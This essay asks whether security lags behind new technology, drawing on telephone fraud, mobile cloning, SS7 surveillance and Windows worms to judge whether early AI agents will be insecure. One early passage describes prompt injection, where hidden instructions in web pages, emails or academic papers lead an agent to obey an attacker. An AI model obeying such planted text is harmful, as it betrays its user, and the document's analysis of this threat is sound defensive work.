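# Does security lag behind new technology, and will early AI agents be less secure than later ones?

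## The claim that new technology is sold before it is secured

Security lag is the time between when a technology is widely adopted and when most of its users are protected against the main known attacks on it. The usual example is the personal computer. Early operating systems let any program read or alter nearly anything on the machine, and the protections buyers now expect arrived years after PCs became common. Some security writers treat this pattern as a rule for new technologies and now apply it to AI agents.

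An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. Examples include Perplexity's Comet, a browser that reads web pages and acts on them for its user, and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Agents read text from strangers, so an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent may follow them instead of its user's. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, an essay for the newsletter Second Thoughts, Steve Newman wrote that the security of the first agents was roughly where Windows security stood in 1995.

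### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the claim is that every wave of computing technology starts insecure and becomes secure. *The Security Evolution of Core Technologies*, a newsletter post from Project Vail, comes close to making this claim. It reviews personal computers, email, websites, messaging and search engines, finds that each began with little or no protection and gained it as use and attacks increased, and concludes that AI "shouldn't be any different". Email is the most striking example. Messages once travelled as plain text through servers that would forward anything for anyone without filtering spam. Now mail servers encrypt messages in transit and check who sent them, and most mail programs filter spam by default.

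The word "every" makes the strong form easy to refute in principle, because one counterexample is enough. This could be a widely adopted technology whose users still lacked protection against its main attacks after, say, twenty years, or one whose makers secured it before they sold it widely. In practice, "becomes secure" needs a deadline, because a defender of the claim can otherwise reply that the fix is still on its way. The list in the post also has a selection problem. Project Vail notes that spam and phishing would have destroyed email's usefulness if nobody had acted against them. Nobody would then count email among the core technologies today. The items on the list are new protections, and they don't show that fraud or theft fell.

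The weak form of the claim is that early sellers underinvest in security. They spend less on it than well-informed buyers would pay for, or less than it would be worth to everyone the flaws harm. This form does not predict whether later products will be more secure. It would be false if sellers racing for a new market spent as much on protection as informed buyers would have paid for. An insecure early product is not enough to confirm it, since the attack may have been unforeseen or the protection impossible to build at any price. Better evidence comes from cases where engineers already had a fix and the seller left it out.

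### Three meanings of "less secure"

People who call an early product less secure may have any of three quantities in mind. One is success per attack: the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the forbidden action. Another is the number of exposed systems, meaning those in use that an attacker can reach and that still have the flaw. The last is total harm, in money, stolen data or lost time. A rough formula connects them:

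total harm = exposed systems × attacks per system × success per attack × loss per success

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first version of a product has one million users and 20% of attacks on it succeed, while a later version has twenty million users and 5% of attacks succeed. Each attack is now a quarter as likely to succeed, but if attackers target each user as often as before and steal as much each time they succeed, total harm is five times as high.

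How often attackers try each user changes over time, because they go where the targets are. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped found the economics of security, discusses this in *Economics* (2020), a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*. Most malware writers of the 2000s and 2010s targeted Windows rather than Mac or Linux because there were more Windows machines to infect. Mac owners were therefore safer whether or not Macs were harder to break into. Over the same years, the number and lifetime of exploitable flaws in Windows fell with each release, but attackers improved too. According to Anderson, the general pattern of cybercrime hardly changed during the 2010s, even though phones replaced laptops and companies moved their servers to the cloud.

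A new product may be very easy to attack yet cause almost no harm, because too few people use it for attacks to be profitable. Security researchers call the time between a product's release and the first discovery or exploitation of its flaws the honeymoon period. Personal computers had a long one. Newman points out that they went on sale in the late 1970s and that viruses became a serious problem ten to fifteen years later. When he wrote his essay, he knew of no real attacks on agents outside researchers' tests, unless one counts academic papers with hidden instructions for AI tools to give a good review. He did not expect attacks to remain this rare.

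### Four dates for every case

Telephone networks, Windows PCs, the web, smartphones and connected household devices had very different flaws. What they do share is a sequence of events that historians can date:

- wide adoption, when the technology is in ordinary use among the people it is meant for
- first large-scale harm, when an attack or fraud hits many users or costs a great deal
- a fix becoming available, when a maker or a standards body releases protection against the main attack
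- the fix reaching most users, when more than half of the systems in use have that protection

Security lag is the time from a technology's wide adoption to the day a fix reaches most users. The dates of the harm and of the fix help explain a long lag. If years pass between them, the makers were slow or the problem was hard. If the fix exists but takes years to reach most users, the delay comes from devices and software already in use, which a new design does not reach until somebody updates or replaces them. Harm can also come before wide adoption, and a fix can exist before anyone is harmed.

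Researchers who study single flaws make a similar distinction. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, identify six events in a flaw's life: its introduction, discovery, exploitation and disclosure, the release of a patch, and the installation of that patch on a particular machine. They count a flaw's lifetime up to the patch's release, and its "exploitable lifetime" up to the installation, which may come much later. Release dates were public, but they had no data on installation dates, which only the users know. The same will hold for whole technologies. Makers announce a fix on a known day, but how far it has spread among users can at best be surveyed or estimated.

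That last interval matters a good deal. Anderson observed in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that most network attacks of the time used published flaws for which patches already existed. Customers waited to install patches because an update can stop a critical system from working. Vendors also waited. An earlier study of IBM's mainframe operating systems found that the company did not fix a bug until the eighth time customers reported it.

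### Why a race for the market leaves security behind

The standard explanation of why sellers underinvest in security comes from *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001), which argues that insecurity is due at least as much to perverse incentives as to bad engineering. Many people date the study of security economics from this paper.

The paper opens with cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they bore the losses and so spent the money more effectively. Anderson drew the general lesson that security suffers when the party able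 to protect a system is not the party harmed when it fails.

He then turned to software, where three features of the market push towards a single winner. First, a product is worth more to each user the more other people use it, which economists call a network effect. Second, the first copy costs millions to make and further copies cost almost nothing, so rivals who compete on price alone drive the price towards zero and never recover the initial outlay. Third, switching products is expensive for customers. The 2020 chapter illustrates this with a firm of 100 staff, each using a $150 copy of Microsoft Office. The firm will move to a free alternative if retraining and file conversion cost less than $15,000, but if they cost more, Microsoft can raise its price. Anderson conceded that economists dispute parts of this theory, but said the simplified version was enough for his purpose.

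In such a market, releasing a product early matters more than its quality. An early product wins users, the users attract developers, and the developers' programs attract more users. A rival that releases a better-built product a year later may find that customers have already chosen. This explains the saying that Anderson called the "Microsoft philosophy": "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". The company meets its release date even if quality suffers, then makes repairs in later versions, funded by the customers it won with the early release. Anderson thought this was perfectly rational in many markets with network effects, and that another company in Microsoft's position would have done the same. Cynics attributed it to a moral failing in Bill Gates, then the head of Microsoft.

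A platform vendor sells a product that others build on, such as an operating system, and depends on complementary developers, the outside companies whose applications make the platform worth buying. Software companies wrote for the PC before the Mac partly because they expected the PC to sell more and partly because it was easier to work with. Security makes a platform harder to work with, because a program that may access only its own files needs more design and testing than one that may access everything. A developer with a choice of platforms will consider that extra work. On Anderson's account, compulsory security would therefore have made a young platform less valuable. Windows NT did have access controls, but it mostly ran applications with an administrator's powers, which made the controls irrelevant.

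The burden that developers avoid usually falls on users. Anderson's example is public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely once they have checked each other's keys. It simplifies the developer's work but leaves the checking to people who are neither able nor willing to do it. Some of the burden falls on third parties. Following the economist Hal Varian, Anderson noted that a computer owner might happily pay $100 for software that protects his own machine, but would hardly pay $1 to stop criminals from using that machine to attack Amazon.

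Buyers are not a reliable check on sellers. In *System Evaluation and Assurance* (2008), a chapter in the second edition of his textbook, Anderson supposed that a rational PC user wants only a medium level of assurance, because a high level is expensive and the user can live with an occasional virus. Vendors supply less assurance than this user wants, and even the level the user wants is lower than would be best for everyone else on the network.

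### Security added after the race

The 2001 paper only partly explains what a vendor does once it dominates a market. Anderson and Moore (2007) complete the explanation in *Information Security Economics*. They argue that a vendor starts with minimal protection while building its dominance and, once dominant, adds security, perhaps more than anyone needs, in a form that makes it harder for customers to leave.

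Security of this kind can be technically good and still do little for the user. The 2001 paper gives the example of some printer companies that put cryptographic checks into their laser printers to recognise genuine toner cartridges. If the owner installed a competitor's cartridge, the printer would quietly drop from 1200 dots per inch to 300. The "attacker" in this case is the printer's owner, looking for cheaper toner. In the 2020 chapter, Anderson summed up the consumer's experience as "poor security, then security for someone else", and cited the security researcher Peter Gutmann's observation that far more effort in Windows went into protecting premium video than users' credit card numbers.

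The 2008 chapter extends the pattern from PCs to mainframes, mobile phones and telephone switchgear, but only in a single sentence, without dates or measurements. It is better read as a hypothesis about those industries than as evidence from them. Makers of defence and healthcare systems, who are not racing to establish a mass platform, do put serious effort into dependable software. This gives the hypothesis some indirect support, because it suggests that better work was possible and that makers of mass-market platforms had reasons not to do it.

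### The market for lemons

Anderson doubts that competition on quality will correct this. His reason comes from the economist George Akerlof, who explained in 1970 how bad used cars drive out good ones.

Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones ("lemons") worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which. A buyer who thinks a car is equally likely to be good or bad will offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons are on offer. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000.

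This market would fail even if only 20 of the 200 cars were lemons, because the average would be $2,800 and the owners of the 180 good cars still would not sell. Real markets seldom lose all their good cars, because many owners have other reasons to sell and will accept somewhat less than the car is worth to them. But price and quality still tend to fall wherever buyers cannot judge what they are buying.

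Security is hard for buyers to judge. In Anderson and Moore's example, someone who cannot tell a good antivirus program from a bad one has no reason to pay $20 instead of $10, so a company that spent more on its product cannot recover the money through a higher price. They add that software can be worse than a lemons market such as used cars, where the seller at least knows the defects, because software vendors often do not know how secure their own products are.

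In his paper, Anderson is pessimistic about independent testing, the obvious remedy. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme for rating computer systems, the government evaluated products it meant to rely on itself. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor chose and paid the evaluator, so vendors could look for the one who would ask the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations under the Common Criteria and found its approach satisfactory in none of them. That is a small sample, and disputed cases are the most likely to look bad, but the incentive he describes is clear enough.

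### One attacker, one defender and a million bugs

The other half of the 2001 argument is arithmetic, and would hold even for a vendor with excellent intentions. Anderson imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which a tester would encounter once in a billion hours on average. The tester would therefore encounter one of the bugs about every 1,000 hours.

The attacker has a day job and manages 1,000 hours of testing a year, so he finds about one bug a year. The defender has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, which together give him 10,000,000 hours of testing a year. At the same rate of one bug per 1,000 hours, he finds about 10,000 bugs. That is 1% of the bugs in the product, so the chance that he has found the attacker's bug is about 1%.

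The paper instead gives 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance. Those figures would need 100,000,000 hours of testing, so the paper seems to have dropped a zero. Correcting the error strengthens Anderson's case. He wrote that the defender would find the attacker's bug after ten years, by which time the attacker would have nine more. On the stated inputs, the defender has only about a 9.5% chance (1 − e^(−0.1)) of having found that first bug after ten years, even though he does 10,000 times as much testing as the attacker. He would have to test for about 69 years to reach even odds.

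Anderson considered three things that might reduce the attacker's advantage. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. The attacker would then need about 100 helpers to find one a year, which is still far less effort than the defence requires. Second, one repair might remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into a runnable program) eliminates a whole class of memory errors. Third, engineers might make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find every bug in it. He did not expect platform vendors to do this soon, because a minimal core would make applications harder to write.

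The calculation also assumes that testers find bugs at random and independently of each other. If attackers and defenders tend to notice the same flaws, the defender does much better than 1%. Some evidence suggests that they do. Anderson and Moore report a finding by the researcher Andy Ozment that flaws in one operating system were likely to be rediscovered. The model covers only the search for bugs, and leaves out monitoring, backups and anything else that limits the damage after a break-in.

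### Why later improvement does not follow

All of this supports the weak claim. The strong claim also requires some force that makes security improve after the early years, and Anderson's argument does not include one. A dominant vendor can afford better protection, but it may not have a reason to provide the kind that users need. The printer cartridge example suggests that it may prefer another kind.

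Patient repair is the most natural candidate for such a force, since "version 3" is supposed to be the one that works. Anderson's later paper on open and closed systems gives the mathematics. Under standard assumptions, after a long period of testing and repair, the probability of a security failure is roughly

E ≈ K/t

where t is the amount of testing so far and K is a constant that depends on how good the code was to begin with. Failures do become rarer, but slowly. After one year of testing, another year halves the rate. After ten years it takes ten more. Meanwhile the vendor keeps adding features, and the new code brings fresh bugs with very little testing behind it. Anderson thought that software might settle into a rough balance in which each version's new code cancels the gains from repairs since the last one. A product in that state never gets it right, at version 3 or at version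 30.

The evidence is mixed on whether people find flaws in software less often as it ages. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for long periods. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, followed fifteen versions of the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years. They found that discoveries of flaws became less frequent in the code that predated the study and had not changed since. This code made up 61% of the lines in the latest version.

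Shi and colleagues extended the work to 263 flaws over 22 years of OpenBSD and 1,630 flaws over nine years of the Firefox browser. Both products became less vulnerable over time, but newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. Software seems to become more secure when people leave its code unchanged and keep searching it for flaws. OpenBSD is a favourable case because its developers are known for putting security first, and a commercial platform that doubles in size every few years may not improve in the same way. Counts of flaws also do not measure how many users are exposed or how much they lose.

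Competition could instead push vendors to improve security. *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) models a market in which attackers prefer large platforms because malware spreads further there. In equilibrium, a platform's market share depends on the square root of the ratio of its competitor's vulnerability to its own. If share is read as relative to the competitor's, a platform with three times its rival's users has to be one-ninth as vulnerable. Leaders must therefore keep investing in security to keep their share, which is a reason to expect improvement after the early race. However, this is a result from a model, and it depends on users leaving when a platform becomes too dangerous. High switching costs make users less likely to leave, and Anderson's dominant vendors spend their money on keeping those costs high.

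## Telephone networks, from free-call fraud to encrypted mobile calls

The exchanges that connect a long-distance telephone call need commands to open a line, pass on the number and release the line afterwards. From the early 1950s the Bell System, the group of AT&T companies that ran most American telephone service, sent these commands as audible tones over the circuits that carried its customers' conversations. Engineers call this in-band signalling. Because control commands share a channel with users' content, a user who can make the right sounds can issue commands.

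### Tones on the voice line

Weaver and Newell (1954), in *In-Band Single-Frequency Signaling*, explained how the system worked. A steady tone, at 2,600 cycles per second in the newer version, ran along every idle line between two exchanges. To start a call, the near exchange removed the tone, and relays at the far end got ready for a number. To end the call, it put the tone back. Exchanges could send the dialled digits by interrupting the tone, though many used a faster code of paired tones, and nothing in either signal identified its sender.

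The fraud followed from this, as Flory (1990) recounts in *The great blue box phone frauds*. A caller dialled a free or cheap number and then played the idle tone from a small device. The far exchange cleared the call and waited for a new one, but the caller's local exchange received no sign that the call was over and kept the connection open. The caller could then send the tones for an expensive number while being billed only for the original one.

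The Bell System had a good engineering reason to signal with tones in the voice range. It was extending automatic dialling to the whole country, and many of its long-distance lines were too long for the direct-current signals it used over short distances, or had no wires to carry them. Tones would pass over any line good enough for speech, with no extra bandwidth, changes to the line or new signalling equipment along the route.

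Weaver and Newell worried about accidental imitation of the tone. In one series of observations on lines out of New York, they counted 69 false signals, of which 48 came from speech and two from adults whistling. At 2,600 cycles, the long "e" in "feet" caused over 90% of the speech errors. Ordinary speech covers many frequencies at once, so the receivers used energy at the other frequencies to cancel a suspected signal. This worked well against vowels but couldn't stop someone playing a pure tone, which sounded just like a real signal.

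The company already knew how to keep commands away from callers. In a paper printed alongside Ritchie and Menard's *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (1978), C. A. Dahlbom and J. S. Ryan traced the idea of a separate signalling channel to 1922. That year the Bell System began a trial between New York and Philadelphia in which one telegraph circuit carried the commands for 30 telephone lines. The trial's 240 lines stayed in service through the 1940s, but few other routes had enough lines to justify the cost of the machinery and its upkeep. According to Flory, engineers rejected a separate channel in the 1950s as too costly and difficult.

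The Bell System left out a known protection, which appears to be the evidence that the weak claim needs, but Anderson's explanation for such cases fits badly. Bell had a near-monopoly, so it was not racing anyone for customers, and it bore the losses itself, at least until it passed them on in its charges. The cost of changing equipment it already owned held it back.

### Twenty-four years to a separate channel

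The company found its first device for imitating the tones in 1961. It was blue, so all such devices became known as blue boxes. In *Fun with Dick and Jane*, an article for an AT&T magazine from about 1978, Gum and Oxford put losses from all long-distance fraud at about $27 million a year. Much of this fraud involved no electronics. People gave invalid credit card numbers or charged calls to strangers. The company could prove losses of only about $1 million a year from electronic devices. Gum and Oxford thought the true figure might be many times greater, but they were AT&T employees arguing for tougher laws and had no reason to understate it.

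Even at ten times the proven figure, blue-box fraud would hardly have justified rebuilding the long-distance network, so it is doubtful that the Bell System spent too little on prevention. It chose detection and prosecution instead. Bell Laboratories developed equipment that scanned lines for fraudulent calls, and in 1976 the authorities arrested 160 users of blue boxes and convicted 144 of them. A well-known blue-box user, interviewed for the same magazine, claimed that AT&T already had technology that would stop 95 to 98% of blue boxes and cost less than all its security staff, but nobody seems to have tested this.

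The separate channel went into service in May 1976, between exchanges in Madison, Wisconsin, and Chicago. It fixed the security problem, but fraud was a minor reason for building it. Ritchie and Menard listed four faults of the old system: it was slow, it could carry few kinds of signal, it was open to interference and fraud, and it needed expensive equipment at both ends of every line. A call across several exchanges could take 10 to 20 seconds to connect. Engineers had known all this for years, but tones suited electromechanical exchanges, and the company had a very large investment in them. Electronic exchanges created the opportunity for change because they needed a faster way to send data to each other anyway.

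Meanwhile the old design was still spreading. AT&T and the British, German and French post offices designed a signalling system for undersea cables that again put tones on the voice circuit. The international standards body adopted a modified version after studies that ended in 1964, three years after the discovery of the first blue box. Dahlbom and Ryan's list of the main reservations about this standard includes slow connections and the small number of signals, but not fraud. The standard was still in use on every undersea cable in 1978.

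The Bell System planned to have the separate channel on about 80% of its lines between long-distance exchanges by 1985. If it kept roughly to that plan, the fix reached most of these lines in the early 1980s, around thirty years after tone signalling came into wide use and twenty years after the first known fraud. A few rural exchanges kept the tones much longer. According to enthusiasts, the last known exchange to use them in the continental United States, at Wawina in Minnesota, stopped in June 2006.

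### Cloned analogue phones

First-generation mobile phones, which went on sale in the United States in 1983, identified themselves by broadcasting two unencrypted numbers, one for the handset and one for the account. Anybody with a suitable radio scanner could pick up both numbers and program them into another phone. The network could not distinguish this "clone" from the original, so it billed the clone's calls to the victim's account. According to the Los Angeles Times (1997), about 43 million of the 44 million wireless phones in use in April 1997 were still analogue and broadcast their numbers this way.

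This fraud cost far more than blue boxes did. Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff (2001), in *Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US*, estimated the loss from cloning and a related trick at about $800 million a year by 1995, and found that the industry had virtually eliminated both by the end of the decade. Gregson (1999), in *IS WIRELESS FRAUD ON THE DECLINE?*, reported the industry association's figures for all wireless fraud, which fell from more than $800 million in 1996, or 4% of revenue, to around $150 million in 1998. About half of the 1998 total was subscription fraud, in which people open accounts under false pretences, leaving about $75 million for cloning and other technical fraud.

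These figures are uncertain. An executive at the mobile operator AirTouch, whom RCR Wireless quoted in late 1998, expected losses of $450 million for that year, three times the association's figure. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Cellular Telephone Cloning* (2000) gives two estimates of the average loss per cloned phone, $760 from the industry association and $1,606 from the Secret Service. Fraud specialists told Gregson that operators often recorded subscription fraud as bad debt, and that falling call prices reduced the dollar loss without reducing the number of fraudulent calls. Some of these specialists sold fraud-prevention products, but their points are reasonable. Their points apply much less to cloning, because operators could see that fraud happening, and nobody Gregson quoted disputed that cloning had fallen sharply.

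Several measures ended phone cloning. Authentication let a phone prove that it held a secret without broadcasting that secret. Radio fingerprinting detected small differences between phones' transmitters, so operators could identify a clone even when it sent the right numbers. Some operators also looked for impossible patterns, such as calls from New York and Miami half an hour apart on the same account. New digital networks helped too. Fingerprinting and pattern checks ran in the operator's network, so they protected customers who kept their old phones. This is probably why losses could fall so fast even though nearly all phones were still analogue in 1997.

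The operators also had a strong motive to stop fraud, because they paid for fraudulent calls instead of charging the victims. The same arrangement made American banks careful about cash machines. Congress helped in April 1998 with a law that removed the need to prove an intent to defraud when someone knowingly possessed cloning equipment. The technical measures were already spreading by then, so the law can explain only part of the fall.

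There were still gaps. Tom McClure, the association's head of fraud prevention, said cloning had been "successfully eliminated", but explained that he meant products to prevent it existed and each operator decided whether to buy them. A small operator would not spend $10,000 to solve a $2,000 problem. Criminals could then use clones of a large operator's phones in the small operator's area, so the small operator's decision harmed the large one. Even so, if wide adoption dates from the early 1990s, the security lag was only five to ten years, much shorter than the lag for blue boxes.

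### Encrypted calls and false base stations

GSM, the second-generation mobile standard launched in Europe in 1991, had protection built in from the start. Each SIM card holds a secret key. The network sends the phone a random number, the SIM computes a reply from the number and the key, and the network checks the reply. The key is never sent over the air, so a scanner can no longer pick up what is needed to clone a phone. GSM also encrypts calls between the phone and the base station, in many countries with a cipher called A5/1.

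The designers kept A5/1 secret, but researchers had reconstructed it by 1999. In 2000 Alex Biryukov, Adi Shamir and David Wagner published attacks that could find a call's key within minutes on a single PC, using a short stretch of known cipher output and a great deal of computation done in advance. In 2003 Elad Barkan, Eli Biham and Nathan Keller showed how to attack the cipher without known output. They also showed that phones used the same key for A5/1 and a much weaker cipher, so an attacker could make a phone use the weaker one and recover the key for both. In 2009 a project led by Karsten Nohl published precomputed tables for A5/1, which spared later attackers most of the work. The cipher was publicly broken less than twenty years after it was designed, while GSM was becoming the most widely used mobile system in the world.

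The other flaw, which did not depend on the cipher, is that a GSM network checks the phone but the phone does not check the network, so it will connect to any transmitter that behaves like a base station. *IMSI catchers* imitate a base station with a strong signal and collect the subscriber identity numbers of nearby phones, which lets their operators track people, as *Security in 5G Networks* (2023) describes. Both police and criminals use them.

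Third-generation networks, which opened in Japan in 2001, also had to prove their identity to the phone. The phone checks that a message comes from someone who knows the SIM's key and is not a recording of an old one. This mutual authentication made it much harder to pose as a base station and intercept calls. Phones still sent the identity number unencrypted when they first registered with a network. The fifth generation added a way to encrypt it.

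Third-generation networks offered a fix for interception from 2001, but phones kept accepting second-generation connections because their owners travelled to places that had nothing better. An attacker who could force a phone onto the old standard could therefore still exploit its flaws. In 2021 Google added an Android setting to refuse second-generation connections, but left it off by default. An operator can't close this gap by shutting down its own second-generation network, because the attacker brings his own base station and needs only a phone that will connect to it.

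Third-generation coverage alone is therefore a poor guide to when the fix reached most users. Most people had phones capable of mutual authentication long before they had phones that required it. Backward compatibility makes a new standard easy to sell, but it also lets the old attack keep working.

### The separate channel had no way to check its senders

Encryption on the radio link protects a call only as far as the base station. Beyond it, operators still depend on signalling between exchanges. Since the 1980s, most have used Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), a successor to the Bell System's separate signalling channel. Callers cannot reach the channel that carries SS7 commands, so a blue box does not work against it. But SS7 does not reliably verify which operator sent a command, and it does not encrypt its traffic.

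This was a reasonable choice when only a few telephone companies, many of them state monopolies, were connected. More than 1,000 operators now exchange these signals, according to IlSoftware.it's *Reti mobili sotto attacco* ("Mobile networks under attack"). Some lease their network addresses to other firms. A surveillance company with such an address can pass for a legitimate operator, according to Al Jazeera's *كيف تراقبنا إسرائيل عبر شركات الاتصالات؟* (2026) ("How does Israel monitor us through telecom companies?").

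The abuse is hard to block because it resembles normal network traffic. When a subscriber travels abroad, the home operator has to locate the phone to deliver calls. Location requests are therefore routine, and a malicious request may differ from a legitimate one only in who sent it and why. Similar misuse can divert calls and text messages, including the codes banks send to confirm a login.

The problem became widely known in 2014. *No Place to Hide that Bytes won't Reveal* (2015) cites a Washington Post report that anyone with access to SS7 could track people almost anywhere in the world. A survey, *On Security Research Towards Future Mobile Network Generations* (2017), concluded that attackers were actively using SS7's flaws. By then vendors were selling a partial fix, firewalls that screen incoming SS7 messages.

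Fourth-generation networks introduced Diameter, a replacement for SS7 designed to include encryption and authentication between networks. The survey found that this had not solved the problem, because networks translate SS7 messages into Diameter to keep old and new systems connected, which lets some old attacks through, and because researchers had found flaws in Diameter itself. CNews' *Сотовые сети превратились в инструмент международной слежки* (2026) ("Cellular networks have become a tool of international surveillance") also reports a finding by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, that operators had not fully deployed Diameter's security features and still relied on the same kind of trust as SS7.

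Citizen Lab's investigation also shows the attacks in use. IlSoftware.it reports that in late November 2024, requests for the location of a prominent subscriber in the Middle East arrived in quick succession under network addresses from countries including Cambodia, Sweden and Uganda. *Israeli telecommunications infrastructure used to track people in over 10 countries* (Dag and Dincel, 2026) reports more than 15,700 attempts to locate phones since November 2022, while CNews reports more than 500 for what appears to be the same period and countries. The two may be counting different parts of the investigation. Both totals are tiny compared with the billions of phones in use, but each attempt targeted a chosen person, so the count is a poor measure of the harm.

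Better signalling would not stop every attack from inside the network. In November 2026 the security company Enea described hackers who had taken over equipment inside mobile networks and intercepted calls and texts, mainly those of Taiwanese subscribers (Kovacs, 2026, *SilentAir Hackers Intercept Calls, SMS From Inside Mobile Networks*). Encryption between phone and base station does not protect against hackers inside the network.

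Regulators in Britain and the United States have begun to tighten the rules on leased network addresses. It is hard to establish how many subscribers have an operator that filters SS7 properly, partly because governments have treated the subject as sensitive. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, spent two years in a legal fight to obtain an official assessment of SS7's security, and received it with parts blacked out.

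SS7 is probably the most serious counterexample to the strong claim. It has been in wide use for more than thirty years, its main weakness has been public for twelve, and many subscribers still depend on an operator's goodwill for protection. A defender of the claim could reply that firewalls may already protect most of them, and the public evidence can't rule that out. But subscribers can't check whether a firewall protects them or install one themselves.

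## Personal computers: Windows from 1995 to 2007

Windows 95, which Microsoft released in August 1995, helped bring the PC to a mass market. It could not stop one program from changing another program's files, so a virus that arrived with a game could write itself into the word processor. Microsoft already sold Windows NT, which could prevent this, but did not release a version for home users until 2001.

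### Why any program could change any file

An operating system can protect a file by keeping a list of the users who may read or change it. When a program asks for the file, the system looks up the user who started the program and refuses if that user isn't on the list. Windows NT had worked this way since its launch in 1993. Windows 95 used a file system inherited from MS-DOS, Microsoft's operating system of the early 1980s. That file system kept no such lists, so Windows 95 couldn't refuse a request based on who had started the program.

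MS-DOS dated from a time when a PC ran one program at a time for one owner, and programmers had come to rely on unrestricted access to the machine. Second Thoughts explains that closing off that access would have broken thousands of programs that millions of people used. NT did block some of those programs, and it needed more memory than most home PCs had.

This fits Anderson's account of a platform vendor that puts developers' convenience ahead of security. It is harder to say whether Microsoft gave buyers less security than they would have wanted. Most homes had no internet connection in 1995, and even a well-informed buyer might have preferred a computer that ran the old software.

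Since Microsoft could not change the design, it and the antivirus companies blocked one technique at a time. Early viruses added their code to the end of a program, so antivirus software began to look for files that had grown. The Chernobyl virus of 1998 evaded this check by hiding its code in unused gaps inside the file, which left the length unchanged. It wiped the data on many computers and permanently damaged some. Second Thoughts cites an estimate of sixty million infected machines, which seems high because it would have been a sizeable share of all the PCs then in use. The virus spread on Windows 95 and its close successors but could not spread on NT.

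The real remedy was to move everyone to NT. That took years because applications had to move as well as users, and the NT line reached ordinary homes only with Windows XP in October 2001. Even then, the protection was incomplete because XP normally gave home users an administrator account, and a program that an administrator starts can change almost anything. Anderson had already made the same complaint about how people used NT.

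### Code Red and Nimda

The attacks that finally changed Microsoft's priorities were worms that hit the NT line. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. These worms send a malformed message to a service that accepts network connections, take control of the service and use its permissions. File permissions give little protection when the service is already allowed to open nearly every file.

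The Code Red worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software that the company had released a patch for in June 2001. The first version chose targets with a random number generator that always started from the same value, so every infected machine tried the same list of addresses, and most attempts went to computers that other copies had already reached. According to CAIDA, an internet measurement group in San Diego, the second version gave each copy a different starting value and so a different list. *Code-Red*, a study by Moore, Shannon and claffy based on 45 days of network data, found that this change let the worm infect more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours on 19 July.

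They also cite an estimate that Code Red and its later strains cost more than $2.6 billion, or about $7,200 for each machine infected on 19 July. Later strains infected additional computers, so the true average was lower. The cost is much less certain than the number of infected machines, because estimates of this kind depend heavily on how one prices lost working time.

Nimda followed on 18 September 2001. It spread through email attachments, shared folders and infected web pages as well as flaws in the web server, so an organisation that had patched its servers after Code Red could still be infected through an employee's email.

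### The Trustworthy Computing memo

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates emailed all of Microsoft's full-time employees a memo saying that security now came before new features. He called the programme Trustworthy Computing and wanted computing to be as dependable as electricity, water and the telephone. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* traces the memo to Code Red, Nimda and the "I Love You" email worm of 2000.

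There was also a more personal cause. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the security engineer Michael Howard recalls explaining software flaws to Gates at a two-hour meeting in December 2001 and giving him a copy of his book, *Writing Secure Code*. Gates had read it by the following Monday. A few days later Craig Mundie, another senior executive, shared his own four-part plan, which covered security, privacy, reliability and business practices.

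Some outsiders were skeptical. *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (Cherry, 2002) counted this as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but gave it a better chance than the others because it came from the top of the company. In *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002), an analyst at the research firm IDC said that Microsoft had patched one program after another without reconsidering the architecture that let attackers in. Gates's memo cited a change to the email program Outlook as an example of progress. The Register, a technology news site, replied that it had taken years of public humiliation to get Microsoft to stop Outlook from launching malicious attachments automatically.

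Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) set out how outsiders could judge Microsoft's progress, since the company would have to earn trust, not just announce it. Microsoft did at least commit substantial resources. A summary on the website of USENIX, an association of computing researchers, cites a New York Times report that 7,000 Microsoft programmers would stop development for all of February 2002 to train in security, a total of nearly 600 person-years.

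### Blaster and the firewall that was off

Worms continued to spread because the memo did not fix the software people already had. Blaster appeared on 11 August 2003 and attacked a service in Windows 2000 and XP that lets one computer run a task on another. Few home users needed this service, but it accepted messages from the internet anyway. Microsoft had released a patch 26 days earlier, but most owners had not installed it.

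Outside estimates in the first weeks put the number of infected machines at several hundred thousand. Data from Microsoft's clean-up tool later suggested at least eight million. Outside observers can undercount infections because they count internet addresses, and a whole office of PCs can share one address. Since most of the world's PCs ran versions of Windows, a worm could find new machines to infect almost anywhere.

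Since 2001, XP had included a firewall, a filter that blocks connections the user did not ask for. It would have stopped Blaster on most home computers that connected directly to the internet, but Microsoft had left it off by default, largely because it interfered with games, file sharing and other programs that wait for connections. In August 2004, Service Pack 2, a free update to XP, finally turned the firewall on for everyone who installed it.

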